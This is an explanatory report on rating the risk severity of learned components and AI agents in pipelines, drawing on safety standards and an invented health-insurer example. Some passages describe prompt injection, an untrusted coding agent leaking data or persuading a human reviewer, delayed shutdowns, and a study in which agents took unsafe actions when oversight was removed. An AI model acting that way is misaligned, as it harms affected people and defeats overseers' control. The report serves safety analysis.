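# Rating the risk severity of learned components in AI agent pipelines

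## What a severity rating says about a learned component

A severity rating states how bad the consequences could be if one part of a system goes wrong. When that part is a machine-learning model, the rating depends on what people do with the model's output, so the same model with the same error rate can have very different severity in two places. Suppose a publisher and a clinic use the same classifier (a model that assigns each input to one of a few categories) to sort incoming messages into "read now" and "can wait", and it mislabels three in a hundred at each. The publisher runs it on newsletters sent to its staff, so a mistake means that somebody reads a newsletter a day late. The clinic runs it on messages from patients, so a mistake can mean that a message about chest pain sits unread over a weekend.

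*The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) gives similar examples. An image classifier that helps to diagnose melanoma can do more harm than one that identifies Lego bricks. A slightly inaccurate text scorer matters little when it comments on ungraded homework, somewhat more when it grades school assignments, and a great deal when it marks national exams that decide university entry. A rating based only on the scorer's accuracy would be the same in all three uses.

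A **learned component** is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data, such as a language model, a classifier, or an embedding model (which turns text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings). Components form a **pipeline** when the output of one becomes the input of another, in a chain or a branching graph. Many pipelines now contain an **agent**, a language model that chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as a search engine, a mailbox or a payment service. A **final decision** is an action or judgement that takes effect outside the pipeline, such as a payment, a deletion or a refusal of treatment. At the clinic, the classifier's label is an intermediate output, and the final decision is the patient's place in the queue.

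**Severity** is how bad the worst credible consequence is, whatever its probability. **Likelihood** is how probable the harmful event is. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993) defines a hazard's severity by the "worst credible mishap" it could cause, meaning the worst result that could plausibly follow in the actual setting. The worst imaginable result is nearly always death on a large scale, so rating by that would give almost every hazard the maximum score and make the ratings useless for telling hazards apart.

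Risk usually means severity and likelihood combined. Tan and colleagues adopt such a definition from the International Organization for Standardization. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a later edition of the 1993 standard, also defines risk this way. It sorts each pairing of severity and probability into High, Serious, Medium or Low and calls the result a risk level. A trustworthy probability is hard to obtain for learned components, so the term needs a different definition here. A component's **risk level** is the final rating that raters reach by starting from its severity, then allowing for its influence and any independent checks between its output and the harm. Influence is how far the component's output determines the final decision relative to the other evidence used.

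Influence and checks change the risk level but not the severity. Suppose a nurse at the clinic reads every message within the hour, whatever label the classifier gives it. The classifier now has little influence, so its risk level can fall. But an overlooked message about chest pain is as dangerous as before, and if the clinic later drops the nurse's review to save money, the risk rises again. If severity and risk level are recorded separately, the clinic can see what its low rating depends on, which a single merged score would hide.

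The 2012 edition from the Department of Defense complicates this, because it counts reducing the severity of a mishap among the things a safety measure can do. The two positions are compatible because safety measures act on different things. A hard cap on payment size changes the final decision itself, and with it the worst credible outcome, so the raters should rate that decision afresh. A reviewer who catches most wrong payments makes the harm rarer but doesn't reduce the size of the payments that are missed.

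### Two directions

Errors pass through a pipeline from model to decision, but raters assign severity in the reverse order, starting from the decision. Suppose the clinic also takes voicemail. A speech model transcribes each call, the classifier labels the transcript, and scheduling software places the patient in the queue. If the speech model drops the words "chest pain", the classifier receives a harmless-looking message and the scheduler puts the patient at the back. Raters start with the queue, ask what the worst credible outcome of a wrong place in it would be, and assign that severity to the classifier and then to the speech model.

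Someone who rates components in the order that errors pass through them starts with the speech model and can judge it only by how its job sounds. Transcription sounds clerical, so the model gets a low rating, although a patient's life may depend on its transcript.

It is also a mistake to give a model a lower severity rating because it is several stages away from the decision. Later stages may correct or ignore its error, but they may also pass it on unchanged or make it worse. Measuring which of these happens helps estimate how probable the harm is, whereas severity is how badly off the patient will be if the error gets through.

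### Where the practice comes from

Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails because they have records of many identical valves. For software, the 1993 standard from the Department of Defense says that the probability of a single function failing is "difficult at best" to determine, because each program is generally specific to its application and past failures give no basis for a forecast. An appendix therefore recommends rating software by the severity of the hazard and the software's degree of control over the hazardous equipment, both of which people can determine from the design.

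In the standard's hardware table, the worst scores mark a risk as unacceptable, but the worst score in the software table means only that the team should put more resources into analysis and testing. The 2012 edition keeps the argument almost word for word, turns the recommendation into a requirement, and adds a warning that the software table "is not an assessment of risk". The approach is still in force. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists a September 2023 revision as the current edition.

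Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues, in work for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, developed a way to quantify the failure probability of software in the digital control systems of nuclear plants. They use a Bayesian belief network, a graph of conditional probabilities, to link the quality of the development work to the number of defects left in the software, and the defects to the chance of failure. So the military standard probably overstates the case against estimating this probability for conventional software. It is less clear that the nuclear method would help with a learned component, whose behaviour comes from data rather than from code that people wrote and checked line by line. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) notes that the data act as the component's specification, that no data set covers every possible input, and that verification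 has to rely on testing.

Testing does produce an error rate, but an overall rate of three wrong labels in a hundred doesn't show how likely the classifier is to miss an urgent message. According to the National Academies, training tends to achieve a low overall error rate by accepting worse performance on rare cases, and the error rate climbs when those cases become more common. At the clinic, the urgent messages are the rare ones. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 20 messages in 1,000 are urgent. A classifier that misses all 20 and mislabels 10 of the others has made 30 mistakes, which is the advertised 3%. The best argument for starting from severity is that the rater doesn't have to trust the overall error rate.

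Simulation engineers and bank supervisors developed a similar practice for a different reason. They were worried about decisions that relied on calculations. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) grew out of the agency's response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. It suggests rating a simulation by the consequence of the decision it supports and by its influence on that decision. The rating helps determine how strictly the standard's 43 requirements apply. A simulation that supplies the only evidence for a decision on which lives depend is a clear candidate for all of them. The agency sees no critical reason to impose them where a wrong decision would have negligible consequences. NASA (2026) has since issued a new handbook for applying the standard.

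A US bank supervisor published a bulletin on examining credit scoring models as early as 1997. According to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a note by the law firm Orrick, supervisors withdrew that bulletin in April 2026, along with the broader guidance they had used since 2011. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies jointly issued the replacement, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which traces model risk to the decisions people make using a model's output. It also notes that similar models at two banks may present different risks, and that an accurate model can still be high-risk if a bank misapplies it. A bank judges how material a model is from its exposure (how much business depends on the output) and its purpose, and more material models get more rigorous testing and oversight. A vendor therefore can't supply a finished severity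 rating with its model, because it doesn't know how the customer will use the model.

### Why agents strain these methods

The Federal Reserve guidance excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece, says bankers will have to decide for themselves how to handle agents. Consequence-based rating can in principle apply to agents, but the older methods require someone to list the hazards or decisions first, and that list is hard to complete for an agent.

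A conventional program that files documents will still file documents tomorrow, but an agent picks its tools while it is running. An agent with access to a file store, a mailbox and a payment service may use any of them during a task, including in an order that nobody tried in testing. Its usual behavior is therefore a poor guide to which final decisions it can reach, and its permissions are a better one.

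An agent also works from one shared context, the accumulated text that the model reads each time it chooses a next step. This context includes instructions, retrieved documents and the results of earlier tool calls. A retriever (a component that fetches relevant documents) may have supplied a page to answer a harmless question, and ten steps later that page is still in the context when the model decides whether to pay an invoice, even though a diagram of the system may show the retriever connected only to the question-answering step. Under the banking guidance, banks should consider risk in aggregate, including dependencies among models and reliance on the same data, which partly covers this problem. But the guidance was written for models that a bank can list, with fixed links between them.

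If an outsider gets a sentence into a document that an agent reads, the model may follow it as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection. An error rate measured on ordinary test messages doesn't cover this case, because an attacker chooses the input that works. This strengthens the argument for starting from severity and makes a low likelihood estimate harder to defend.

### Who uses the rating

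Test teams use a severity rating to decide how much work a component deserves. At the top of the five levels in the 2012 military standard, the team must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At the fourth level, safety-specific testing is enough. If a programme leaves the top-level work undone, the Department of Defense requires it to record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager must then decide whether to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

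Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, written for the US Navy, point out that that top level requires analysis of the code, and that a team could probably never complete all the required tasks for a machine-learning function. They advise making the function less critical by reducing either the potential harm or the model's autonomy. For an agent, the people who administer its tools can do this through permissions, for example by letting it draft a payment but not send one.

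Managers use the severity rating to decide which outputs a person reads before they take effect, who approves a change of model, and how often someone checks the logs. The best and worst classifiers on the market would receive the same severity in the same clinic, so managers should not read a high severity as a criticism of the model. Improving a model's accuracy is useful, but it does not lower the severity.

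The procedure for arriving at a rating runs as follows:

1. Map which outputs feed which final decisions.
2. Rate the worst credible outcome of each final decision.
3. Carry that severity back to every component whose output can reach the decision, and judge each component's influence.
4. Measure how errors travel between the stages.
5. Decide which checks are independent enough to lower a risk level.
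6. Model the threats: who or what could make the system do harm, by which route and with what result.
7. Settle how to rate any component whose failure modes (the specific ways in which it can go wrong) are unknown.
8. Set the testing, permissions and review that the risk level calls for, and revise the rating when the pipeline changes.

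## Mapping which outputs feed which decisions

Raters can carry severity back from a final decision only if they know which components feed into it. The usual record is a directed graph, in which each component is a node and an arrow, or edge, runs from one component to another wherever the first one's output can become the second one's input. The arrows end at the final decisions. A team's existing architecture diagram is rarely enough, because people draw those diagrams to explain how a system should work and tend to leave out caches, filters and other supporting components.

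### The insurance example

From here on, this report uses an invented health insurer as its worked example, and all the insurer's numbers are illustrative. The insurer has five learned components that handle claims and requests for treatment.

| Component | What it does | Where its output goes |
|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Turns scanned invoices and doctors' letters into text and data fields | Fraud scorer, planner agent |
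| Clause retriever | Finds the passages of the customer's policy that seem to apply | Planner agent, letter writer |
| Fraud scorer | Scores how suspicious each claim looks | Planner agent |
| Planner agent | Chooses what to do with a case and calls the tools that do it | All four final decisions |
| Letter writer | Writes the text of letters to customers | Outgoing letters |

The planner decides when a letter goes out and to whom. The letter writer supplies the wording, which goes straight into the letter and does not return to the planner. The planner can trigger four final decisions:

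- send a letter to a customer
- pay a claim of up to 5,000 euros, with no human review
- pay a larger claim after an adjuster (an employee who assesses claims) approves it
- refuse urgent treatment, with no human review.

### From permissions back to inputs

Raters should first list the final decisions, working from the agent's tools and permissions rather than its logs. Suppose the insurer's planner refused urgent treatment in none of the 10,000 logged cases. Refusing urgent treatment still belongs on the list, because the planner's account in the claims system allows it.

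Tool names are also not enough, so somebody has to look up what each tool's credentials permit and what happens after the tool runs. If a hospital's booking software cancels an operation whenever a claim's status becomes "closed", a tool that can change the status can in effect refuse treatment. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) offers a suitable notation, a permission graph in which an arrow means that one party may access or influence another. For example, a user has an arrow to her own calendar but not to a colleague's, and the agent has its own arrows.

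The map includes a limit only if something outside the model enforces it. The insurer's payment service, for example, rejects any unreviewed payment above 5,000 euros, so that limit is included. Refusal of urgent treatment would stay on the list even if the planner's prompt included an instruction against it, because a model may not follow its instructions.

Raters then work back from each decision. They ask what determines its content (the amount, the payee, the wording) and what determines whether it happens. They repeat both questions for every component they reach, and stop where information enters from outside, such as in a hospital's letter. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) describes software that analyses agent code from a similar starting point, a security-sensitive operation, and builds the graph of dependencies around it.

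The refusal of urgent treatment depends on the planner, which uses outputs from the reader, the retriever and the fraud scorer. The fraud scorer also uses the reader's output. A misread diagnosis can therefore contribute to the refusal both directly, as text given to the planner, and indirectly, by raising the fraud score. The text and the score may look like independent evidence even though they have the same source.

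How much detail the graph needs is partly a matter of judgement, but *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) sets a useful standard. Its software draws the graph from an agent program's source code. The nodes are agents, prompts, models, capabilities such as tools, memory stores, and control policies such as a compulsory approval. The edges show which parts belong together, where execution can pass and where information can flow. In the paper's example, a research agent can search the web and hand over to a second agent, which can send email once somebody approves. The two agents also share a session store. Nobody can tell from the code whether the model will search, hand over or send anything in a particular run, so the graph includes every path the program permits.

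The approval has its own node between the second agent and the email tool. At the insurer, the adjuster likewise belongs between the planner and the larger payments, and she needs incoming arrows too. If she sees only the planner's summary of a claim, the graph should show that she depends on the planner. *ACaM* (2026) goes further and gives every data channel a node. This helps with shared storage, because a claim folder that several components write to appears once, with an arrow from each.

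A list of a pipeline's components doesn't show how they connect. Wang and colleagues ran several inventory tools on 100 agent programs, and one produced 3,615 entries, mostly models and software packages, with no links between them. On a sample of 60 programs, their own software found a median of 17 nodes and 28 edges per program, compared with 4 nodes and no edges for one earlier mapping tool and 2.5 nodes and 2 edges for another. Wang and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and a bigger graph may contain false edges, so the figures are better evidence of what the older tools missed than of how accurate the new one is.

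### What maps leave out

Some models go unnoticed because neither customers nor employees see their output. The insurer's clause retriever probably contains two such models. An embedding model helps find the policy clauses closest in meaning to the claim. A reranker then reorders the results and passes on only the top few. If the planner receives five clauses and the reranker puts an exception to an exclusion in sixth place, the planner gets the exclusion without the exception.

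A router chooses which model or procedure handles a case, so a wrong choice can cause an urgent request to be treated as routine. A safety classifier blocks text that looks harmful, but it may also block a doctor's letter that frankly describes a self-inflicted wound, leaving the planner to decide without it. An automatic grader is a model that scores the work of other models. If the insurer adopts whichever version of the planner scores best, the grader influences every later decision, even though it seems to sit outside the pipeline.

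An inner model is worth drawing as a separate node when somebody can replace it on its own or when another component also uses it. The worked example keeps the retriever as a single node for brevity.

Edges are easier to miss than components, because some run through storage and connect events months apart. An agent with long-term memory may write a note about a customer in March and read it in June, although no line of code leads directly from one event to the other. Wang and colleagues draw such a link as a path from the writing agent through the memory store to the reading agent. Neither of the two earlier mapping tools recovered any data flows. A cache, which keeps copies of earlier results to save time, creates the same kind of link. If it holds an error page in place of a document, every later case that needs the document gets the error.

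The slowest feedback loop runs through training data. If the insurer retrained its fraud scorer every year on past cases and treated the planner's refusals as confirmed fraud, the planner's mistakes would shape the scores it receives a year later. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes a related loop at a company whose coding agent reads the existing codebase before each task. Over months, the agent's work becomes part of the tests and documentation that people use to judge its next contribution. The analysis is based on public documents and includes no measurements of this effect, but the edge follows from the design, because the agent both writes to the codebase and reads from it. A scan of the agent's source code is unlikely to reveal an edge that runs through retraining, so raters have to ask the people who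 assemble the training sets.

Stored letters can also feed decisions. If the insurer filed copies of its letters in the customer's folder and the document reader read that folder, the letter writer could influence payments and refusals. In the worked example, the insurer keeps the copies elsewhere.

### Why a shared context connects everything

The clauses that the insurer's retriever sends to the planner are among the inputs when the planner writes a refusal, even if they were sent only to help it choose the right letter. The planner is a language model, which produces its output in small pieces of text, called tokens, and computes each one from the text in its context. It produces tool calls the same way, writing the name of a tool and details such as an amount, and ordinary software then carries out the call.

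A label such as "use this passage only for the letter" is just more text in the context. It may well weaken the passage's effect on other decisions, but the passage can still influence them.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a case that involves no attacker. A calendar agent can list events, change them and send email. A user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to the colleagues. It needed to read the calendar entry to find the clash, but the entry was still in its context when it wrote the email.

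The component graph therefore has a path from each model input to every action that the model can take. The clause retriever reaches all four of the insurer's decisions, including the refusal. This rule overstates many connections, and in a long session almost every input will seem to reach almost every action. Doshi and colleagues mention research on labels that track sensitive text through a context without treating the whole context as contaminated. But such labels often take a lot of work to assign by hand, and software that infers them can be wrong. For severity ratings, an extra path is a smaller mistake than a missing one, and raters can still record that a clause has little influence on refusals.

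A real separation has to come from outside the model. The insurer could run two planners, one with the tools for letters and payments and one with the power to refuse treatment, and give each only the documents it needs. Any message between the planners would add a new edge to the map. For the calendar agent, Doshi and colleagues suggest masking unrelated events before the model writes the email.

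### Unrolling loops

An agent's planner calls a tool, reads the result and chooses again, so the graph has an arrow from the planner back to itself. This loop isn't a problem if raters only want to know whether an output can reach a decision, because a search through the graph can skip nodes it has already visited. It matters when they need to know the order of events or how often an action can happen.

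Raters fix this by unrolling the loop into time-stamped copies. They replace the single planner node with one copy per step, up to a maximum depth T, and draw an arrow from each copy to the next, so that all arrows point forward in time. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) uses this technique for inventories of agents at financial institutions, with software around the agents that enforces T. If all n components are in the loop, the unrolled graph has n × T nodes. At the insurer, only the planner repeats, so an illustrative limit of 12 steps gives 12 planner nodes and 4 others.

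The unrolled graph makes it easier to see how much the insurer could pay out in a single run without human involvement. Each of the 12 planner nodes has an arrow to the unreviewed payment of up to 5,000 euros. At one payment per step, the total could reach 60,000 euros unless the payment service also caps it.

The maximum depth has to cover the whole loop, and programmers sometimes get this wrong. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, describe a program that calls a model, adds the result of any web search the model requests to the conversation, and calls the model again. The code contains an exit command, but it exits only an inner loop, so the outer loop continues for as long as the model keeps requesting searches. The researchers scanned 6,549 repositories of agent code and confirmed 68 failures of this general kind in 47 projects, under 1% of those scanned, although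 the scan covered only loops that are visible in source code. Where nobody can state a maximum depth, raters should assume that the agent can repeat its actions without limit.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar graph that gains a uniquely numbered node for each tool call as the agent runs. This graph is useful for finding arrows that the raters forgot, but it can't replace a map of everything the system permits because it records only a single run.

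### Mapping control as well as data

Most of these graphs mainly follow information. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, follows control, meaning who can direct what and how they learn the result. Leveson, in *STPA Handbook*, starts from the premise that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even when none of them has failed. The method has four steps:

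1. Name the losses that the people affected would find unacceptable, and the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss under the worst conditions. One loss at the insurer is a patient's death. The matching hazard is that a patient urgently needs treatment that the policy covers and has no approval for it.
2. Draw the control structure. Controllers, which may be people or software, issue control actions, and feedback tells them what happened. The planner controls small payments and refusals, the adjuster controls large payments, and a manager can switch the planner off.
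3. Take each control action and ask when it would be unsafe to omit it, to take it, to take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to continue it for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out why a controller might act in that way. The reason may be a software fault, missing feedback, a false belief about the state of the system, or a conflict between goals.

The questions in step 3 turn up cases that the component graph does not contain. The graph shows that the planner may refuse treatment that the policy covers. It does not show that a refusal may stay in force after the hospital has sent new evidence, or that the planner may leave a request undecided over a weekend, since there is no arrow for an action that never happens. Doshi and colleagues, who adapted STPA to their calendar agent, likewise arrived at a rule that the agent must notify everyone after a change, so the agent can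 break the rules by failing to send an email as well as by sending an indiscreet one. In the teaching slides *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) makes the related criticism that diagrams that break a system down into functions don't help anyone notice that a necessary function is missing.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies all four steps to a published scenario in which an AI company lets an agent of unknown trustworthiness work on its code. It traces one of 18 listed hazards, the transfer of sensitive data to outsiders, to possible technical, human and organisational causes. For example, the command that clears the agent's memory might fail, with no feedback to reveal the failure. Staff might delay a shutdown because the company wants the work finished, or might lack the authority to insist on one. The agent might also talk a human reviewer into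 approving something suspicious. A data-flow graph can show that the agent's text reaches the reviewer, but not that a security team lacks authority.

This is a demonstration on paper. The scenario's existing safety argument was only a sketch, so the gaps STPA exposed in it are weak evidence that STPA is better than other structured methods, and Mylius does not claim that it is. Mylius cites a Google pilot on service reliability that provides some evidence of practical value. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects. Google estimated that finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

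In 2026 Carlucci and colleagues ran STPA on a generic AI company with an internal coding agent. In one of the unsafe actions they describe, the command to stop the agent comes too late, either because the company's procedure takes too long or because the warning is waiting in a queue. The connection from the safety team to the agent works in this case, so a map without times would not show the delay. With a related method, they found that published safety frameworks name someone who may expand a model's deployment but no one who may reduce it. They present their hazards as possibilities for a company to check against its own records, and they accept that other analysts might have drawn the control structure differently.

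*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a safety-analysis tool that relies on a language model. The hazards include a report released with unresolved validation errors and a model call that nobody logs. Unlogged calls are another reason not to build a map from logs. If raters use a language model to draft their map, they should check for the same faults.

Less guidance exists for pipelines with several learned components. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) compiles prompts that help analysts find AI-related causes of lost control, but it covers one simple control arrangement and leaves systems with multiple agents to later work. STPA can also hide the parts that need a rating. An embedding model issues no commands, so analysts can easily absorb it into a larger box in the diagram. Carlucci and colleagues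 deliberately folded lower-level mechanisms into larger control loops to keep their model readable.

Raters therefore still need the component graph. They can draw it first and then ask the questions from step 3 about each final decision. At the insurer, they would record an undecided request for urgent treatment as a form of refusal, since a patient still waiting on Monday has gone without treatment either way.

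## Rating the consequences of each final decision

A map shows which components feed the insurer's four final decisions, but not how much harm each decision could do. Rating that harm requires a severity scale, which is a short list of categories with written thresholds. Without thresholds, a sales manager might use "serious" for an angry customer, while a doctor might use it for a patient's death.

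### Four categories and their thresholds

The 2012 standard from the US Department of Defense, known by its number as MIL-STD-882E, has four categories.

| Category | Harm to people | Environmental damage | Loss of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
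| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

A hazard belongs in the highest category for which it meets any one threshold. A fault that could cost $50,000 and kill one person is therefore catastrophic. The money column covers repairs, clean-up, injuries, liabilities and known fines.

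These thresholds still appear to be in force. GlobalSpec lists Change 1, from September 2023, as the current revision. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) explains that this revision mainly added civilian harm to the standard. The changes it lists include a definition of civilian harm that extends to essential services, but none alters the severity table. By 2024 a working group had counted 62 gaps in the standard and was considering a fuller revision, 882F, according to conference slides from the NDIA, a US defence industry association. The Department of the Air Force (2026) was still citing 882E in May 2026.

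The money thresholds suit weapons programmes and would be useless to the insurer, because every payment below $100,000 would count as negligible. The Department of Defense lets a programme use different definitions if it derives them from the standard's tables and gets formal approval. The insurer can do the same. In the worked example, it keeps the four names and the column on harm to people, drops the environmental column, and sets its money thresholds at 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million euros. Whoever approves the scale should do so before anyone rates a decision. Otherwise, the raters may be tempted to move a threshold to get the answer they want.

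### How the automotive standard divides the question

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, uses three separate scales, which Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* sets out:

- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries, or life-threatening ones that the victim may not survive).
- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4 and measures how probable it is that the car will be in a situation where the failure could hurt someone.
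- **Controllability** runs from C0 to C3 and measures how easily the driver could still prevent the harm. At C2, according to Jama Software's *A Complete Guide to Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL)* (2023), most drivers could do so.

Another table combines the three scores into an integrity level from A to D, with a class below A where ordinary quality management is enough. A failure with the top score on all three scales (S3, E4, C3) gets level D, the strictest. Lowering any one score by one class gives level C. If the same fatal failure could hurt someone only in an unusual situation (S3, E2, C3), the level is B. ISO is revising the standard's current edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), and has a draft of at least one part of the next edition out for comment.

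A failure that can kill stays at S3 even if nearly every driver would brake in time. An engineer who reads the scores can see whether a low level comes from mild injuries or from the expectation that the driver will avoid the crash. Recording severity and risk level separately gives the insurer the same benefit.

Controllability is harder to apply to the insurer. A driver can notice the car drifting and steer it back. A patient whose treatment the insurer refuses may not learn of the refusal for days, may not know it is wrong, and may be too ill to argue. Raters shouldn't assume the person affected will catch the mistake.

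### What digital actions add

Injury and cost thresholds are little help in rating actions such as sending, deleting or publishing. Raters also need to ask whether somebody can undo the action, how many people it affects, how long the error is likely to go unnoticed, and whether the damage can spread to other systems.

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents respond to risk, uses six dimensions that cover most of this. Their basic division comes from research on natural disasters, which separates the strength of a hazard from the conditions that turn it into damage. Harm intensity describes what the action itself does, and the other five dimensions describe the conditions around it.

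| Dimension | Question | Less risky | More risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm intensity | How harmful is the action's direct output? | An email with a scheduling error | An email with leaked passwords |
| Scale | How many people, files or services does the action touch directly? | One recipient | All employees |
| Target susceptibility | How sensitive or defenceless is the target? | An adult who knows technology well | A child |
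| System dependency | How much else relies on the target? | A personal draft | A company-wide email template |
| Oversight | Can anyone stop the action before it takes effect? | Compulsory confirmation | Automatic execution |
| Reversibility | Can anyone restore the earlier state? | A file in the recycle bin | A secret that is already public |

Boundary rules stop raters from counting the same fact twice. Sending a list of passwords to one person or to a thousand has the same harm intensity but a different scale. If an action affects a component that many others rely on, the wider damage counts as system dependency. The existence of backups counts toward reversibility, not target susceptibility. An action can also rate high on one dimension and low on another. For example, permanently deleting an unimportant cache is irreversible but harms almost nobody.

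Oversight is a check, so raters should leave it out of the severity rating and consider it later, when they decide whether to lower the risk level.

Shang and colleagues do not include time until detection as a dimension. Raters should add it, because a decision can often be reversed only for a limited time. A bank may be able to recall a payment on the day it goes out, but probably not after the recipient has emptied the account.

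### Whether agents notice the difference

A company might avoid some of this work if its agent were more careful when the stakes rise. Shang and colleagues tested whether agents are. They started with 157 records of agents using tools for ordinary tasks, with no attacker involved. They cut each record at the first sign of risk and, where they could, made a second version that stopped just before the harmful action. This gave them 211 unfinished records.

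They then had language models rewrite the circumstances along one dimension at a time, leaving the user's request and the agent's earlier steps unchanged. In one example, a user wants a computer shut down at midnight. The computer is running video-editing software in the original and a monitor in an intensive care unit in the rewrite. Other models reviewed the rewrites and rejected those that changed more than the intended dimension. The researchers also wrote paired versions of many scenarios, one in which the agent could safely do what the user asked and one in which it could not. For each of the 1,249 items in the final set, 20 models had to produce the next thought and the next action, and a panel of three language models judged the results.

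The five frontier models acted unsafely in 27% to 40% of cases where there was no safe way to fulfil the request, compared with 5% to 7% where there was. In the cases with no safe way, they treated the risk as a reason for concern 62% to 79% of the time. Models that mentioned a risky fact without treating it as a concern still acted unsafely in 75% to 95% of cases.

Models performed worst when oversight or scale changed. In cases with no safe way to complete the task, the average rate of unsafe action was 60% for changes to oversight and 57% for changes to scale, compared with 38% for harm intensity. Of 86 cases in which a model had acted safely on the original record, 45 became unsafe when the rewrite removed the chance of review. When the rewrite increased the scale, 14 of 78 became unsafe. Across both kinds of rewrite, the models did not treat the change as a concern in 77% of the unsafe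 cases, and in another 22% they identified the danger but proceeded anyway.

One of the oversight cases is less convincing than it appears from the totals. A user asks an agent to send a file of customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers to an outside marketing agency. Eight of nine models at first held back in some way. In a rewritten version, the user approved the transfer in advance, described the file as standard marketing contacts and became unavailable, and all nine models sent it. The user's permission gave the agent a new reason to proceed, so the rewritten case tests deference as well as attention to risk.

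The study has other limits. Its panel of judges was one of several compared with human reviewers, and a larger panel matched human judgments of whether an action was safe in 79% of the sampled cases. The test also covers only the agent's next step, and its frontier models are from the generation of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so newer ones may do better. Even so, the models' weakness on scale is a good reason for people to set severity ratings in advance. A spending limit in the payment service still applies if the planner fails to detect that it is handling 10,000 claims instead of one.

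### Worst imaginable, worst credible or expected

Rating a decision by its worst imaginable outcome keeps raters from dismissing a disaster as far-fetched. Raters have little experience with agents, so an outcome that seems far-fetched may only be new. Attackers also look for the worst result they can cause, not a typical one. These are good reasons to start with the worst imaginable outcome, but raters who stop there will put almost every decision in the top category.

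The expected outcome is the average loss, calculated as the sum of p × c over all outcomes, where p is the probability of an outcome and c is its cost. This is the right figure for budgeting for routine errors. If 2% of small payments are wrong by an average of 300 euros, the insurer should budget 6 euros per payment.

Expected cost is a poor basis for rating severity. A guaranteed loss of 1,000 euros and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 10 million euros have the same expected cost, but the second could close a small insurer. Calculating expected cost also requires probabilities that nobody has for a learned component, and a price for a human life.

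The worst credible outcome avoids both problems, but it depends on what the raters find credible. That judgement lets a rough idea of likelihood back in, and a team under pressure to launch may find very little credible. Raters can guard against this by writing out the route to the harm, one event at a time. Each event must be possible with the system's actual permissions and in the place where people use it. For a refusal of urgent treatment, the route might look like this:

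1. A poor scan blurs the diagnosis in a doctor's letter.
2. The document reader outputs a milder condition.
3. The planner refuses the treatment on a Friday evening.
4. The hospital postpones the operation.
5. The patient dies on Sunday.

None of these events is strange, so the death is credible. Deaths at every hospital in the country are imaginable but not credible, because all those hospitals would have to follow one insurer's software over their own doctors' advice.

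If the insurer can show that hospitals reliably operate anyway and argue about the bill later, this may count as a check and lower the risk level, but not the severity.

The military standard also limits how much a low probability can reduce the risk rating of a severe hazard. In its matrix, a catastrophic mishap is a Medium risk even if it is improbable, which generally means a probability of less than one in a million. A negligible mishap that happens frequently is also Medium. A catastrophic hazard can fall below Medium only if it is eliminated, and the Department of Defense does not accept training or warnings as elimination.

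### Rating the batch as well as the single decision

A document reader that misreads a new invoice layout may repeat the mistake on every invoice with that layout, whereas a human adjuster who misreads an invoice makes one mistake. A single overpayment of 200 euros is negligible on the insurer's scale, but 10,000 of them would cost 2 million euros, which is critical.

The total is high because the errors have the same cause. If the reader instead made unrelated mistakes on 1% of 10,000 claims, and each cost 200 euros, the insurer would lose about 20,000 euros. The insurer could not predict the larger loss from an error rate measured on a mixture of old layouts.

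Raters can estimate the size of a batch with a simple product:

batch loss = loss per decision × wrong decisions per day × days until somebody stops them

If the error affects 500 claims a day and the accounts department takes 20 days to notice, the insurer loses 200 × 500 × 20 = 2 million euros. Daily monitoring that stopped the error after one day would cut the loss to 100,000 euros. This lower figure depends on the monitoring working, so raters should use the longest delay they find credible. A daily limit on total payments gives a more reliable bound because ordinary software enforces it.

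The earlier estimate of 60,000 euros covered 12 payments in a single run of the planner. A batch can span thousands of runs, so limiting the steps in each run doesn't limit the size of the batch. Where a decision can repeat, raters should record one severity for a single case and another for the largest credible batch.

### Harms without a price

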